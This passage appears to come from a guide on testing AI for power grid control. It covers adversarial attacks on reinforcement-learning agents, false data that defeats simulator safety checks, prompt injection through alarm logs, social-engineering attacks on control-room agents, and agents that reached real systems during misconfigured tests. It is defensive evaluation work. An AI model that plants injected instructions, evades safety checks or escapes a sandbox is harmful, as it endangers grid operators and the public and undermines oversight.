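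The same rule affects simple strategies. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 episodes, fewer than the program that did nothing, because each reconnection could expose a region to attack again. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on a smaller grid, agents facing an opponent reconnected lines three or four times per episode on average, much more often than without one. An agent's results without an opponent are therefore poor evidence of how it would handle attacks.

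Training an agent against an adversary can help it avoid blackouts. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, the agent trained against a learned adversary had no blackouts in 10 evaluation episodes, while every other model had at least one. Ten episodes are too few to show that blackouts are rare. If the episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the blackout rate would still be about 26%.

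An average can also hide an agent's weakness to the loss of one particular line. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) therefore tested its agent against the loss of each line separately and found improved robustness across the whole grid. An operator can do the same, starting with the lines whose loss would overload others.

### False observations

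An opponent changes the grid, and the agent observes the change accurately. Testers can instead alter the agent's observations without changing the grid. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) did this with agents for voltage control and for switching in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. Their simulated black-box attacker could see the agents' inputs and query the agents. It tried either to change the agent's action as much as possible or to push part of the grid towards a chosen state.

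In one voltage-control test, the attacker changed demand and renewable generation readings by no more than 5%. The grid then went outside its safe range by more than three times as much as under conventional control. As with other tests of false measurements, an operator should repeat this test with its own bad-data alarm running.

Testers should also combine the two kinds of test, for example by disconnecting a line while the agent's data show it as connected. They can run this test in Grid2Op because the simulator keeps the true grid separate from the observations it gives the agent.

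### Does a simulator check make an agent safe?

Many designs include a check that tries each action the agent proposes on a simulated copy of the grid and blocks the action if the simulation shows a problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) claims that such a check enforces safety regardless of the agent's quality or training data. If so, testers could concentrate on the check, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

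Simulating an action before taking it catches many immediate mistakes, such as overloading a line, splitting the grid or exceeding a generator's limits. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran an existing optimisation program on its own, it completed only 70 of 764 episodes and failed in 485 by requesting impossible changes in generation. Their full program uses the same optimiser but simulates its proposals before acting on them, and only seven of its episodes ended this way. The full program also has other safeguards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone.

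Malik's own results are at odds with the stronger claim. The check blocked any action that it predicted would overload a line. Yet when Malik forced a line outage on a 14-bus grid, peak line loading averaged 114% of the limit under an agent with the check. The check can replace a bad action with no action, but doing nothing doesn't relieve an existing overload. A second agent with a different design and the same kind of check kept the average peak at 85%, so the quality of the agent still mattered. On a larger grid, even an agent without a check survived every episode, so that test was too easy to show whether the check prevents failures.

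When no safe action is available, the agent must warn staff early enough for them to act. The 2021 competition in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) added alarms that direct a human operator's attention to one of three regions. AI4REALNET is developing a tool that predicts when an agent will fail. Bessa reported plans to integrate the project's components at RTE in April 2026. Testers should measure how long before a failure the warning arrives, how many failures occur without a warning, and how often warnings are false.

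The check also simulates only a short period. The 2026 program normally simulates 10 minutes ahead, with an additional safeguard that simulates 40 minutes ahead during an overload. Without that safeguard, the program completed 688 episodes instead of 706. Simulating further ahead does not help with unannounced outages, because the simulation leaves them out. An action can pass because every line stays within its limit, yet leave the grid one failure away from an overload. Checking the N-1 rule for every line would take 186 more calculations per proposed action on the competition grid, or 18,600 for 100 proposals.

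### When the check's own inputs are wrong

The most serious gap appears when the agent and the check use the same faulty data. If a false reading leads the agent to rate a dangerous action as safe, the check will probably pass it too.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid, the kind of local network that delivers power to customers. Xia ran one copy of the grid that represented its true state and another that represented the operator's view, built from the operator's records and measurements. The check used the operator's copy to decide whether solar plants could safely export more power, and the true copy showed whether each decision was right. The results don't depend on what proposes the action, so they also apply to reinforcement-learning agents.

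With accurate data, the check rejected 99% of the unsafe requests that Xia later used in the attack test. When the simulated attacker falsified the solar plants' data, the check approved 95% of those requests, even though it included a bad-data alarm. Asking the same plants for new readings barely helped, because the attacker could falsify those too. A stricter voltage limit, with a 1% margin, still let through 22% of the unsafe requests and blocked every safe one.

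Independent data worked much better. Xia added readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter, and a small trial step before the full change. The check then approved only 3% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, but Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the voltage limit, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary operation. Comparing the meter readings directly with the limit was much more effective than feeding them into the state estimator, where the false data outweighed them.

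Attackers can adapt to an improved check too. Xia's simulated attacker found a weakness that let 87% of unsafe requests through. After Xia fixed the weakness, a new attack designed for the improved check still got 20% through.

Honest mistakes in the operator's records can have a similar effect. A distribution grid carries power on three conductors, called phases, and records sometimes assign a solar plant to the wrong one. With this error, the original check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one approved 12%. The meters helped less because their records contained the same error. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a check on actions proposed by language models. Xia reports that its unsafe approvals rose to 30% when the recorded line ratings were 20% too high. That check also uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, so it would miss a voltage problem even with perfect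 data.

Xia's figures come from one simulated distribution grid. Transmission grids usually have more overlapping measurements, so false data may be harder to hide there. An operator can test this with the same method, using one simulated grid for the true state and another for the data that reach the agent and the check. If both use the same copy, the test can't reveal an error in their shared data.

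## Testing language-model assistants and agents

A language model can write a switching plan for a circuit breaker that does not exist, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent chooses only from actions that its designers have defined. Testers of language models therefore have to check the facts in the answers as well as the effects of any proposed actions.

### What the systems do and how far they have got

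eGridGPT, the NLR prototype, covers most of the jobs that developers have in mind for language models in control rooms. One is handling alarms. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, estimate that transmission operators can receive more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of February 2021, about 100 times the average. They propose a model that works out which event caused a group of alarms and which actions are available.

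eGridGPT would also run studies. If an operator asked whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, eGridGPT's orchestrator, which selects the next tool to use, would write a short program to fetch the data and start a simulation. If the simulation showed outages spreading, the orchestrator would write a second program to try different generator outputs or a switching operation. The digital twin would check the proposed remedy, and a person would make the decision.

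Later slides from NLR show an alarm tool that gives the operator yes-or-no prompts, such as whether to restart a data link, rerun a power flow calculation or change generator output. Testers should hold suggestions about generators to a stricter standard than suggestions to rerun a calculation, because only the generator changes affect the grid.

Power-system agents are language models that call tools, read the results and choose the next step. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes work on them as almost entirely experimental. CAISO's outage assistant got closer to daily use because staff tried it on their own work. Researchers are also designing agents for planning work, as in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026).

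### Wrong facts, units and names

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models, without access to tools, on 200 questions written to measure invented facts and related mistakes. The models correctly answered only 30% of the questions about how a network is connected. They answered 78% of questions correctly when the information was complete, but when essential information was missing, they recognised this 41% of the time. The researchers did not tell the models that they could decline to answer, so a clear instruction might help. Testers can check this by running the same incomplete questions with and without that instruction.

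GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models, correctly answered 28 of the 40 connection questions on its own and 39 after the researchers gave it verified network data. Most of these questions concerned standard test grids, which a model may have seen in training. An operator's own network model is confidential, so an assistant has to look it up. Testers should check what the assistant does when the lookup fails or returns an outdated version.

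In Trashchenkov's tests, one agent reported a fault current (the surge during a short circuit) a thousand times too small. It may have confused amperes with kiloamperes. A program can catch such errors by recalculating the value or comparing it with a plausible range.

Equipment names need a similar check. Two substations may each have a breaker called 12B, and an old procedure may use a name the operator has since retired. Testers should include such cases, and a program should confirm that every device in a switching plan exists and is in the position the plan assumes.

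### Unsafe tool calls

An agent may give a correct final answer after running an unauthorized command, so testers need a log of every tool call. Software outside the model should also decide which calls require approval. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated nuclear control room staffed by five language-model agents. Fixed rules gave each action a level of authority based on the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant, so an agent could not get a dangerous action through by calling it routine.

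The researchers then replayed recorded attacks of up to ten messages, in which the attacker posed as, for example, an outsider, a manager or a supplier. They counted an attack as successful only if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function. This happened in 8.7% to 12.1% of 149 sessions, depending on the model. Because the recordings were not tailored to each model, a determined attacker might succeed more often.

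At least one of the four models failed in about a third of the sessions, and all four never failed in the same session. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have different weaknesses. But if each model failed in a random 10% of sessions, at least one would fail in about 34% of them, so chance could produce a similar pattern. Replaying each session several times with the same model would show whether its weaknesses are consistent.

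### Prompt injection and leaked data

Alarm and event logs can carry prompt injection because outsiders control some of the text in them. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on simulated computer-security logs with gpt-4o-mini, a model several generations old. Their strongest defence cut the average success rate of the attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. But adding defences did not always help. When the model sorted entries into categories, attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 15% of the time if log text was marked as untrusted data, and 33% of the time if the model was also restricted to fixed labels.

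Summaries were the most vulnerable output. With one type of attack and no defence, the model never explicitly called a malicious entry benign, but 96% of its summaries left out the attack, played it down or otherwise went along with the planted text. A test that looked only for false statements would have missed these failures. Testers can give an alarm assistant the same alarms with and without planted text, then check whether the planted text caused the summary to leave out any important alarm.

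An assistant can leak data even without an attacker, because it may have access to documents that its user should not see. Testers can place unique, fictitious records in the restricted files, ask questions as a user without access, and search for those records in the answers and in anything the assistant sends to outside tools. NLR intends eGridGPT to run on the operator's own computers, and says in its slides that NERC's critical-infrastructure rules do not currently allow cloud services. Running a model locally keeps data away from an outside host, but it does not stop the assistant from showing one employee another's files.

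### Benchmarks and what their scores cover

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to test assistants on real grid records. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial records for 761 devices, with two years of hourly readings and nearly 25,000 documents. Its 300 questions require a model to use tools to find and combine several records. Trashchenkov's benchmark has 41 families of engineering task, such as scheduling generators and setting protection. Software recalculates each answer and scores it zero if it breaks a physical or operating limit, even if the explanation is convincing.

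| Source | Test | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 200 questions, no tools | 10, including GPT-5.4 | 39% correct overall; GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 questions, with tools | 9, including GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest, at 74.2% |
| Trashchenkov | 41 task families | 3 agents, including Codex with gpt-5.5 | Codex averaged 0.973 out of 1 on public cases and 0.995 on new ones |
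| Lee and colleagues | 149 attack sessions | 4 | 8.7% to 12.1% of attacks succeeded |
| Pandey and Bhujang | 48 combinations of attack, defence and task | gpt-4o-mini | Average attack success fell from 26.6% to 11.8% |

OpenAI has since released newer models than those in the table, so these scores are out of date. They still show how much a result depends on the test. Codex, which could write and run code, scored close to the maximum on small grids, while the 39% average comes from models without tools, several of them small.

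Average scores also hide different kinds of failure. In PowerBench, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 85% and 89% of questions in the two groups about single devices, but only 49% of those that compared several devices. Kimi-K3 answered fewer than 3% of the comparison questions correctly, although 97% of its tool calls worked and it had read about two-thirds of the necessary evidence. Qwen3.8-Max had trouble using the tools, and in one group of questions 81% of its calls failed. A better tool interface might help Qwen3.8-Max but would do little for Kimi-K3.

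As with reinforcement-learning agents, it is useful to compare language models with simpler software. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 40 problems about where to place small generators. It found the best placement in 20% of cases on its own and in 70% with five rounds of feedback from a power flow program. A simple rule that used the same program found it in 55% of cases. The rule took about 0.02 seconds per problem, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes, but the rule's wrong answers were further from the best placement.

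Other benchmarks cover more of an engineer's work. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides 121 expert-annotated cases in which a model has to turn a plain-language request into a working dispatch calculation. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can complete a whole study, from choosing tools and screening equipment failures to proposing remedies and leaving evidence a reviewer can check.

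### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker is a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other industrial control settings. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory released it in July 2026 as an extension of Mjölnir, the laboratory's AI testbed. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), ordinary benchmarks vary only the model, but performance also depends on the instructions, the user's wording, the tools and the environment.

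Configuration transfer changes one or more of these components and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. Changing one at a time shows which component caused a drop in performance. Suppose the invented operator compares two outage assistants on the same 100 questions:

| Configuration | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 93 correct | 88 correct |
| Questions in dispatchers' shorthand | 90 | 87 |
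| The operator's own equipment names | 71 | 86 |
| Power flow tool returns an error | 64 | 85 |
| Own names and tool error together | 31 | 83 |

Assistant A scores higher on the standard test, but it depends heavily on familiar names and a working tool. It gets 22 fewer answers right with the operator's names and 29 fewer with the tool error. If these effects added up, A would get 42 right with both changes. It gets only 31, so the operator also needs to test combinations of changes that are likely to occur together.

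In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the system fails. The operator might send assistants A and B 10 alarms in a minute, then 50, then 250. If B first omits a critical alarm at 50 and A at 250, B may be the better choice for routine outage reviews and A for summarising alarms in a storm. The operator should repeat each level, because an assistant may pass once by luck. It should also increase other difficulties, such as the number of missing measurements, because an assistant may have a different limit for each.

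Published results also show that changing one component can have large effects. Trashchenkov ran GLM-4.6 in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), and it scored 0.78 in one and 0.44 in the other. Lee and colleagues found that the same defences could lower the success rate of attacks on one model and raise it on another, so an operator that changes models can't assume its old defences still work. The department's announcement of Stormbreaker includes no test results, so there is no public evidence yet of how well it finds such problems.

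### Getting the same result twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Chowdhury and colleagues collected one answer per question from each model, and Trashchenkov ran each configuration once, so neither study measured how much the results vary between runs.

An average score doesn't show whether an assistant answers the same question consistently. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right. If it always misses the same ten, the operator can avoid using it for those topics. If it instead has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time, any answer may be wrong, and its chance of answering one question correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Testers have to repeat the questions to tell these cases apart.

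Testers should also avoid scoring only the best of several attempts, because a dispatcher will often ask only once. Trashchenkov's software repeats a run after an outside fault, such as a dropped connection, but not after a bad answer.

A vendor can change a hosted model without changing its name, whereas a model on the operator's own computers changes only when someone there updates it. Testers should record the version, instructions, tools and settings, and regularly rerun a fixed set of questions. With 200 questions and a score near 90%, chance can easily move the score by three percentage points between runs. A fall to 87% is therefore weak evidence of a change, but a fall to 80% probably means something has changed and the operator needs to retest the system.

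The grader can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents had to locate a fault from indicator readings and customer complaints. All three gave the same correct answer, but the grading program marked them wrong because of an error about which indicators would detect the fault. The program's self-check missed the error because the reference answers came from the same code. Trashchenkov recommends inspecting the grader whenever every agent fails in the same way, though a shared failure can also mean that the task is hard.

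Using a second language model as the grader introduces other errors, because such graders tend to favour fluent explanations even when the decision is unsound. Human graders are slower but can be consistent. For PS-HalluBench, two of its researchers independently graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model wrote them. They agreed on 1,957 and settled the rest by discussion.

Testing a simple simulation instead of the real model can save money but give misleading results. Pandey and Bhujang built such a simulation from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that one type of attack would succeed 92% of the time when the model sorted log entries without a defence, but the attack never succeeded against the real model.

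### A structured method from nuclear power

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) for deciding which tests a language model needs and when. The method is adapted from a framework for evaluating nuclear control rooms. It divides a system's life into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, evaluators consider verification, validation and benchmarking (comparison with other models or earlier versions). Each has an automated and a human form, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation.

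A grid operator could use the same phases for an alarm assistant:

| Phase | Automated check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Equipment names match the network database | Engineers confirm that the procedures are current |
| Development | The model answers a fixed set of questions | Engineers judge answers that have no single correct wording |
| Deployment | Tool calls stay within their permissions | Dispatchers try the assistant on realistic tasks |
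| Monitoring | Software compares this month's scores with earlier ones | Staff review how dispatchers use the assistant |

GAINE allows operators to run fewer than all 24 evaluations for a small update or a low-risk tool, while a safety-critical system may need the full set. Boring and colleagues consider human review necessary when no objective measure of correctness exists, or when a wrong output could have serious operational consequences. In INL's tests of small language models for searching nuclear documents, automated scores did not always match users' experience of the models or their trust in them.

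GAINE helps an evaluator plan tests over the life of a system but does not specify the measurements, while Stormbreaker runs experiments on particular configurations. None of GAINE's 24 categories is specifically for attacks, so a grid operator would have to add attack tests. For example, the operator could plant false instructions in the document library during the data phase and repeat the test during monitoring as new documents arrive.

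## Test environments, hardware and human operators

A forecasting tool or an outage assistant can pass every test on its developer's computer and still fail in a control room, where data arrive late and busy operators make the decisions. Testers therefore try the same system in several environments, starting with recorded data and ending with limited live use. The later environments are more realistic, but each run costs more and a mistake can do more harm.

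### From recorded data to a real power line

Offline testing runs a model on stored data. It costs little because one computer can run thousands of cases overnight, and the main expense is preparing the data. But the stored data don't change in response to the model's actions. Engineers have often also cleaned the data, removing the gaps and late readings that would cause problems for the live system.

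A grid simulator responds to an agent's actions, so testers can see whether an action causes an overload an hour later. Building an accurate network model and keeping it up to date takes work. Tests in a simulator can't show the effects of anything its designers left out. For example, a simulated circuit breaker may open as soon as the agent sends the command, when a real one could be stuck.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to a simulated grid. A computer calculates the voltages and currents at a substation and converts them into signals for a real relay, a device that disconnects faulty equipment. If the relay reacts, the computer disconnects the line in the simulation and calculates new signals. This loop repeats many times a second.

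*Design and Development of a High Fidelity Cyber-Physical Testbed* (Jinsiwale, Maharjan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hardware-in-the-loop testbed for microgrids, small grids that can separate from the main grid and run on their own. It includes relays and controllers from several manufacturers. In one scenario, injected commands forced a microgrid to separate. The researchers consider hardware-in-the-loop testing a reasonable compromise between pure simulation, which is easy to enlarge and rearrange but less realistic, and a physical grid, which is very realistic but hard to rearrange.

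For an AI tool, this kind of test can reveal faults in the connections between software and equipment. A controller might reject an agent's command because the value is outside its range, or a measurement might arrive after the agent has already acted. The test does not reveal errors in the network model, because most of the grid is still simulated.

Apart from the equipment, the main constraint is time, because the simulation has to keep pace with real devices and can't run faster than real time. The 300 failure-free runs needed for a 1% bound on the failure rate would take twelve and a half days if each run lasted an hour. Large grids also take a lot of computing power to simulate. Jinsiwale and colleagues therefore model part of a large network in detail and the rest more simply, so testers have to choose which part to model in detail before they know where the failure will occur.

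A few laboratories have a full-scale test grid. The best known in the United States is at Idaho National Laboratory's desert site. *A decade in the making, Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2022) describes a grid rated at up to 138 kV, with 16 miles of transmission line, up to 32 miles of distribution line and its own command centre. Staff can isolate sections for high-risk tests. In July 2021, researchers used the grid for a cybersecurity experiment on a mobile substation and a set of relays.

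The test grid took almost ten years to design and build and cost nearly $40 million. It has changed since then. A newer Idaho National Laboratory poster, *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)*, lists transmission tests at 69 kV to 345 kV but only five miles of dedicated distribution line, so anyone planning a test should ask what is available.

A full-scale grid shows how real equipment behaves in bad weather or during a deliberately created fault. However, the Idaho test grid's 16 miles of line cannot reproduce the way a failure spreads across several states. There is also little reason to test a load forecast there, because the forecast does not control equipment directly. The grid is more useful for testing AI that does, such as the AI features built into relays that *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) mentions. Huffman describes AI testing on the Idaho grid as future work under the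 laboratory's TAIGR programme.

### Testbeds built for attacks on energy AI

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, the testbed that Stormbreaker later extended. Utilities, vendors and researchers upload AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management, and run adversarial tests on them. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how well it performs when something else fails. Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and by what margin.

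The public description of Mjölnir omits most of what a buyer needs to interpret a result. It gives no pass marks or model results, and it does not specify which attacks Mjölnir runs, how much an attack may change the inputs or how much the attacker knows. These choices can heavily affect the margin between two models, as Islam and Shihavuddin found when they compared detectors of false grid data. A vendor's statement that it tested a product on Mjölnir is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also provides the threat model and the scores.

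An operator should also ask whether the vendor uploaded the whole system or only the model. Testing the invented operator's forecast without the 3 °C check would exaggerate what an attacker could do.

NLR and Cornell Tech are developing their red-teaming framework as part of a project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The project is also producing a software environment for red-teaming AI models and a hardware-in-the-loop testbed. NLR plans the hardware demonstration for the second phase, after the software work. This order saves money because developers can fix faults in the model before using expensive equipment.

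The red team works with the AI's developers in a controlled environment. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* says the laboratory runs its adversarial exercises on the project's models in its ARIES Cyber Range, which combines simulated energy systems with emulated computer networks. Working with the developers gives testers detailed knowledge of the model and speeds up repairs. But the developers also learn what the attacks look like, so a later test should include attacks they haven't seen.

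### Shadow mode and limited live use

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data but its outputs have no effect on operations. This shows how it handles real feeds, including late or missing readings. The grid operator has to pay for secure data connections and for staff to compare the outputs with what happened, and has to wait for the benefits of the new tool.

Shadow mode hides the system's advice from dispatchers, so it can't show how they would respond to it. It also reveals little about rare conditions. If a severe storm hits the area once every two years on average, a three-month trial has only about a 12% chance of including one. If the system is an agent and the dispatchers choose a different action, testers still have to simulate the effects of the agent's choice, starting from the state of the grid at that moment.

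In limited live use, the AI's outputs influence real decisions within set bounds. The operator might use a new forecast to set its reserve only in mild weather, and keep the old forecast running so that staff can switch back. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) argues for introducing such tools step by step, so that staff can learn how the tools work and come to trust them. TenneT's GridOptions tool still leaves full control with the operator.

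Live use shows whether advice arrives in time to be useful. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that manual work on network layout takes about 45 minutes in the relevant planning phase in Germany, while Belgian operators aim for less than 30. Any further studies must also fit into that time. If a tool takes 10 minutes to propose a layout and engineers take 15 to check it, the Belgian team has less than five minutes left to try something else.

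Mistakes in live use can affect customers. A successful pilot can also be misleading, because staff may watch a new tool more closely than they will a year later.

No single environment will find every fault. Suppose the forecasting software mishandles the autumn clock change, so that for one day each forecast refers to the wrong hour:

| Environment | When testers would find the fault |
|---|---|
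| Offline data | The data include a clock change, and nobody has corrected the time stamps |
| Grid simulator | Testers think of the fault and add it; they can then measure the reserve shortage |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Testers include the control room's real data link and set its clock to the right date |
| Full-scale test grid | The same conditions apply, at a much higher cost |
| Shadow mode | The trial includes the last weekend of daylight saving time |
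| Limited live use | The fault appears on the day, when it can affect the real reserve |

### Why the operator belongs in the test

Most grid AI affects the network only through a human operator, so testing the tool alone leaves out the operator's effect on the outcome. The operator may catch the tool's mistakes, or may accept advice that a dispatcher working alone would have rejected. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, leads people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

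The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Dispatchers could similarly be less likely to reject a bad AI plan if their control-room screen lets them accept it with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it.

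Making a tool more reliable does not remove the problem of operator complacency. Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found complacency in both experts and novices, and more of it when the automation was highly reliable. In one study, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and dispatchers catch eight of the errors. After an upgrade, it is wrong in five, but the dispatchers have become less vigilant and catch two, so three errors get through instead of two.

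The largest effect comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to a control room, because a dispatcher can consult other screens and colleagues instead of relying on a single image.

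Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had no expertise in the task and little reason to check the AI carefully. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other such studies found only weak evidence of it. But the radiologists were experts too, so a grid operator can't assume that its professional staff will avoid automation bias.

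Control-room experiments are closer to the conditions on a grid. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. They compared four set-ups, one with AI advice. Their comparison of ordinary alarms with a system that filtered out minor ones shows why the choice of scenario matters. The filter made little difference in two scenarios with few alarms. In a third, with a flood of alarms and a reactor at risk of overheating, the group with the filter made significantly fewer errors and kept the temperature under control for longer, although its settings were less accurate.

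With about 30 comparisons between these two groups, one or two differences would probably look significant by chance. The pattern is still a good reason to test a grid assistant during an alarm flood as well as on a quiet shift.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) also used a control-room simulator. Participants who followed the AI's recommendations more closely tended to have better awareness of the situation, and those who reported that the AI had increased their trust tended to react faster. These are correlations, so the advice may not have caused the better performance. People who already understood the situation may have found the advice easier to follow. The results also don't show whether people who follow good advice would reject bad advice.

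*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* had operators resolve grid equipment-failure scenarios with and without a machine-learning recommender, and examined their performance, mental workload and trust. A grid operator can test for over-reliance with the same design by adding cases in which the recommendation is wrong.

### Would staff notice bad advice?

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a direct test for over-reliance on AI. An investigator secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and observes whether the user rejects them, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. Hunter and colleagues call a user over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the test also needs a measure of unaided performance.

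Suppose the invented operator's dispatchers spot a dangerous switching plan in 90% of cases when working alone, but in only 60% when the AI recommends the plan. The drop of 30 percentage points measures their over-reliance on the AI. If they also spotted only 60% when working alone, the score with the AI would suggest that the task was difficult or their training was poor.

Announcing a drill makes it less realistic, but an unannounced drill on a live system can cause harm. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where staff work under time pressure or make decisions they cannot reverse. Where the danger is always too high, as in nuclear weapons command, they would allow drills only in a training environment. A control room meets enough of these conditions that the grid operator should run its drills on a training simulator.

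A useful drill for dispatchers would include:

- Correct advice in most cases, so that testers can also count how often staff reject a good plan.
- Wrong advice, ranging from a breaker that does not exist to a plan that fails only after a second line is lost.
- Cases in which the tool misses a real overload and gives no warning.
- At least one session with many alarms and a realistic time limit.

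The share of wrong advice is hard to choose. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the opening set were wrong, and errors that common may make people suspicious. At a more realistic 2%, each dispatcher would need about 50 cases to see one error, which takes more than eight hours at 10 minutes per case. The operator could spread the cases over several training days, or accept a higher error rate and treat the result as optimistic.

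Testers can get much of the data from simulator logs, without attaching sensors to anyone. Amazu and colleagues used these logs to measure reaction times and to count the alarms each person acknowledged and the screens and procedures each person opened. In a grid drill, the logs could show whether a dispatcher opened the N-1 results before accepting a plan.

After the drill, the investigator should explain it to the participants, because people who have just been tricked may start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues suggest a simple warning first, then training if the problem continues. If many people make the same mistake, the grid operator may need to redesign the decision process, for example by adding an independent check. Human-factors researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluate AI tools for the grid and work with professional trainers on operators' awareness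 of bias.

The operator also has to know whether staff can manage without the tool. Amazu and colleagues warn that people who have spent long periods watching automation can suddenly become essential when it fails. *W4IPS* (2019) describes a simulator in which Texas A&M University students, in teams of three, ran the South Texas part of a synthetic 2,000-bus grid. Most caused a voltage collapse in the first two rounds, but became more alert to the warning signs with practice. Professional dispatchers should do much better than students, but one who has relied on an AI tool for years may be out of practice.

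A fair test would remove the tool without warning midway through a difficult simulated shift. Testers could record how long the team takes to notice, whether the grid stays within the N-1 rule and how much reserve remains. Running the exercise before the tool is introduced, then again after six months and two years, would show whether the team's skills are fading. If they are, the operator could schedule regular simulator shifts without the tool.

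### What a red team misses when it tests only the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the people, software and organisation around it. They propose testing both the model and the whole system, with the system tested at seven stages: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

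A model test would miss failures in which the model does what its developer intended. For example, the invented operator's 3 °C check might catch a false temperature but send the warning to an inbox that nobody reads at night. An outage assistant might resist every planted instruction but deliver its summary ten minutes after the dispatcher has approved the outage. Or the operator might retire an old forecast but leave its data connection open.

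Majumdar and colleagues recommend looking for such problems with mixed teams that include both subject specialists and technical testers. They also want the operator to track each finding, fix the important ones and check that the fixes have not caused new problems. For a grid operator, a mixed team would include dispatchers, protection engineers and the staff who maintain the data links.

The practical objection to a full exercise is the staff time it takes. Two specialists might test a forecasting model in a week, or 10 person-days. An exercise that occupies eight people for two weeks takes 80, and some of those people are dispatchers who would otherwise be on shift. Software can repeat a model test after every night's retraining, but nobody can run the full exercise that often. The exercise's scope is also harder to define, because a team can always add another supplier or department.

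Majumdar and colleagues base their case for the broader exercise on experience in cybersecurity and on systems theory, and do not measure how many more failures it finds. The examples above still justify it for a tool that influences dispatch or switching. For a tool with less influence, the operator could trace one bad output from the model to the person who would act on it, which might take an afternoon. The operator could repeat this check whenever the surrounding system changes and save the full exercise for major upgrades.

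### Keeping agents inside the test

Agents need stricter isolation than other models because they can act during the test. A forecasting model that fails produces a wrong number, but an agent with a network connection and a valid password can run programs or send commands. Red-teaming makes harmful actions more likely because testers are trying to provoke them. In 2026, agents from more than one AI developer reached real systems during misconfigured tests.

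Telling the agent that it is in a simulation, or instructing it to stay there, is not isolation. The barriers have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions:

1. The test network has no route to the control room, and any connection to the internet is limited to named addresses.
2. Passwords and access keys work only inside the test, and the equipment addresses belong to simulated devices.
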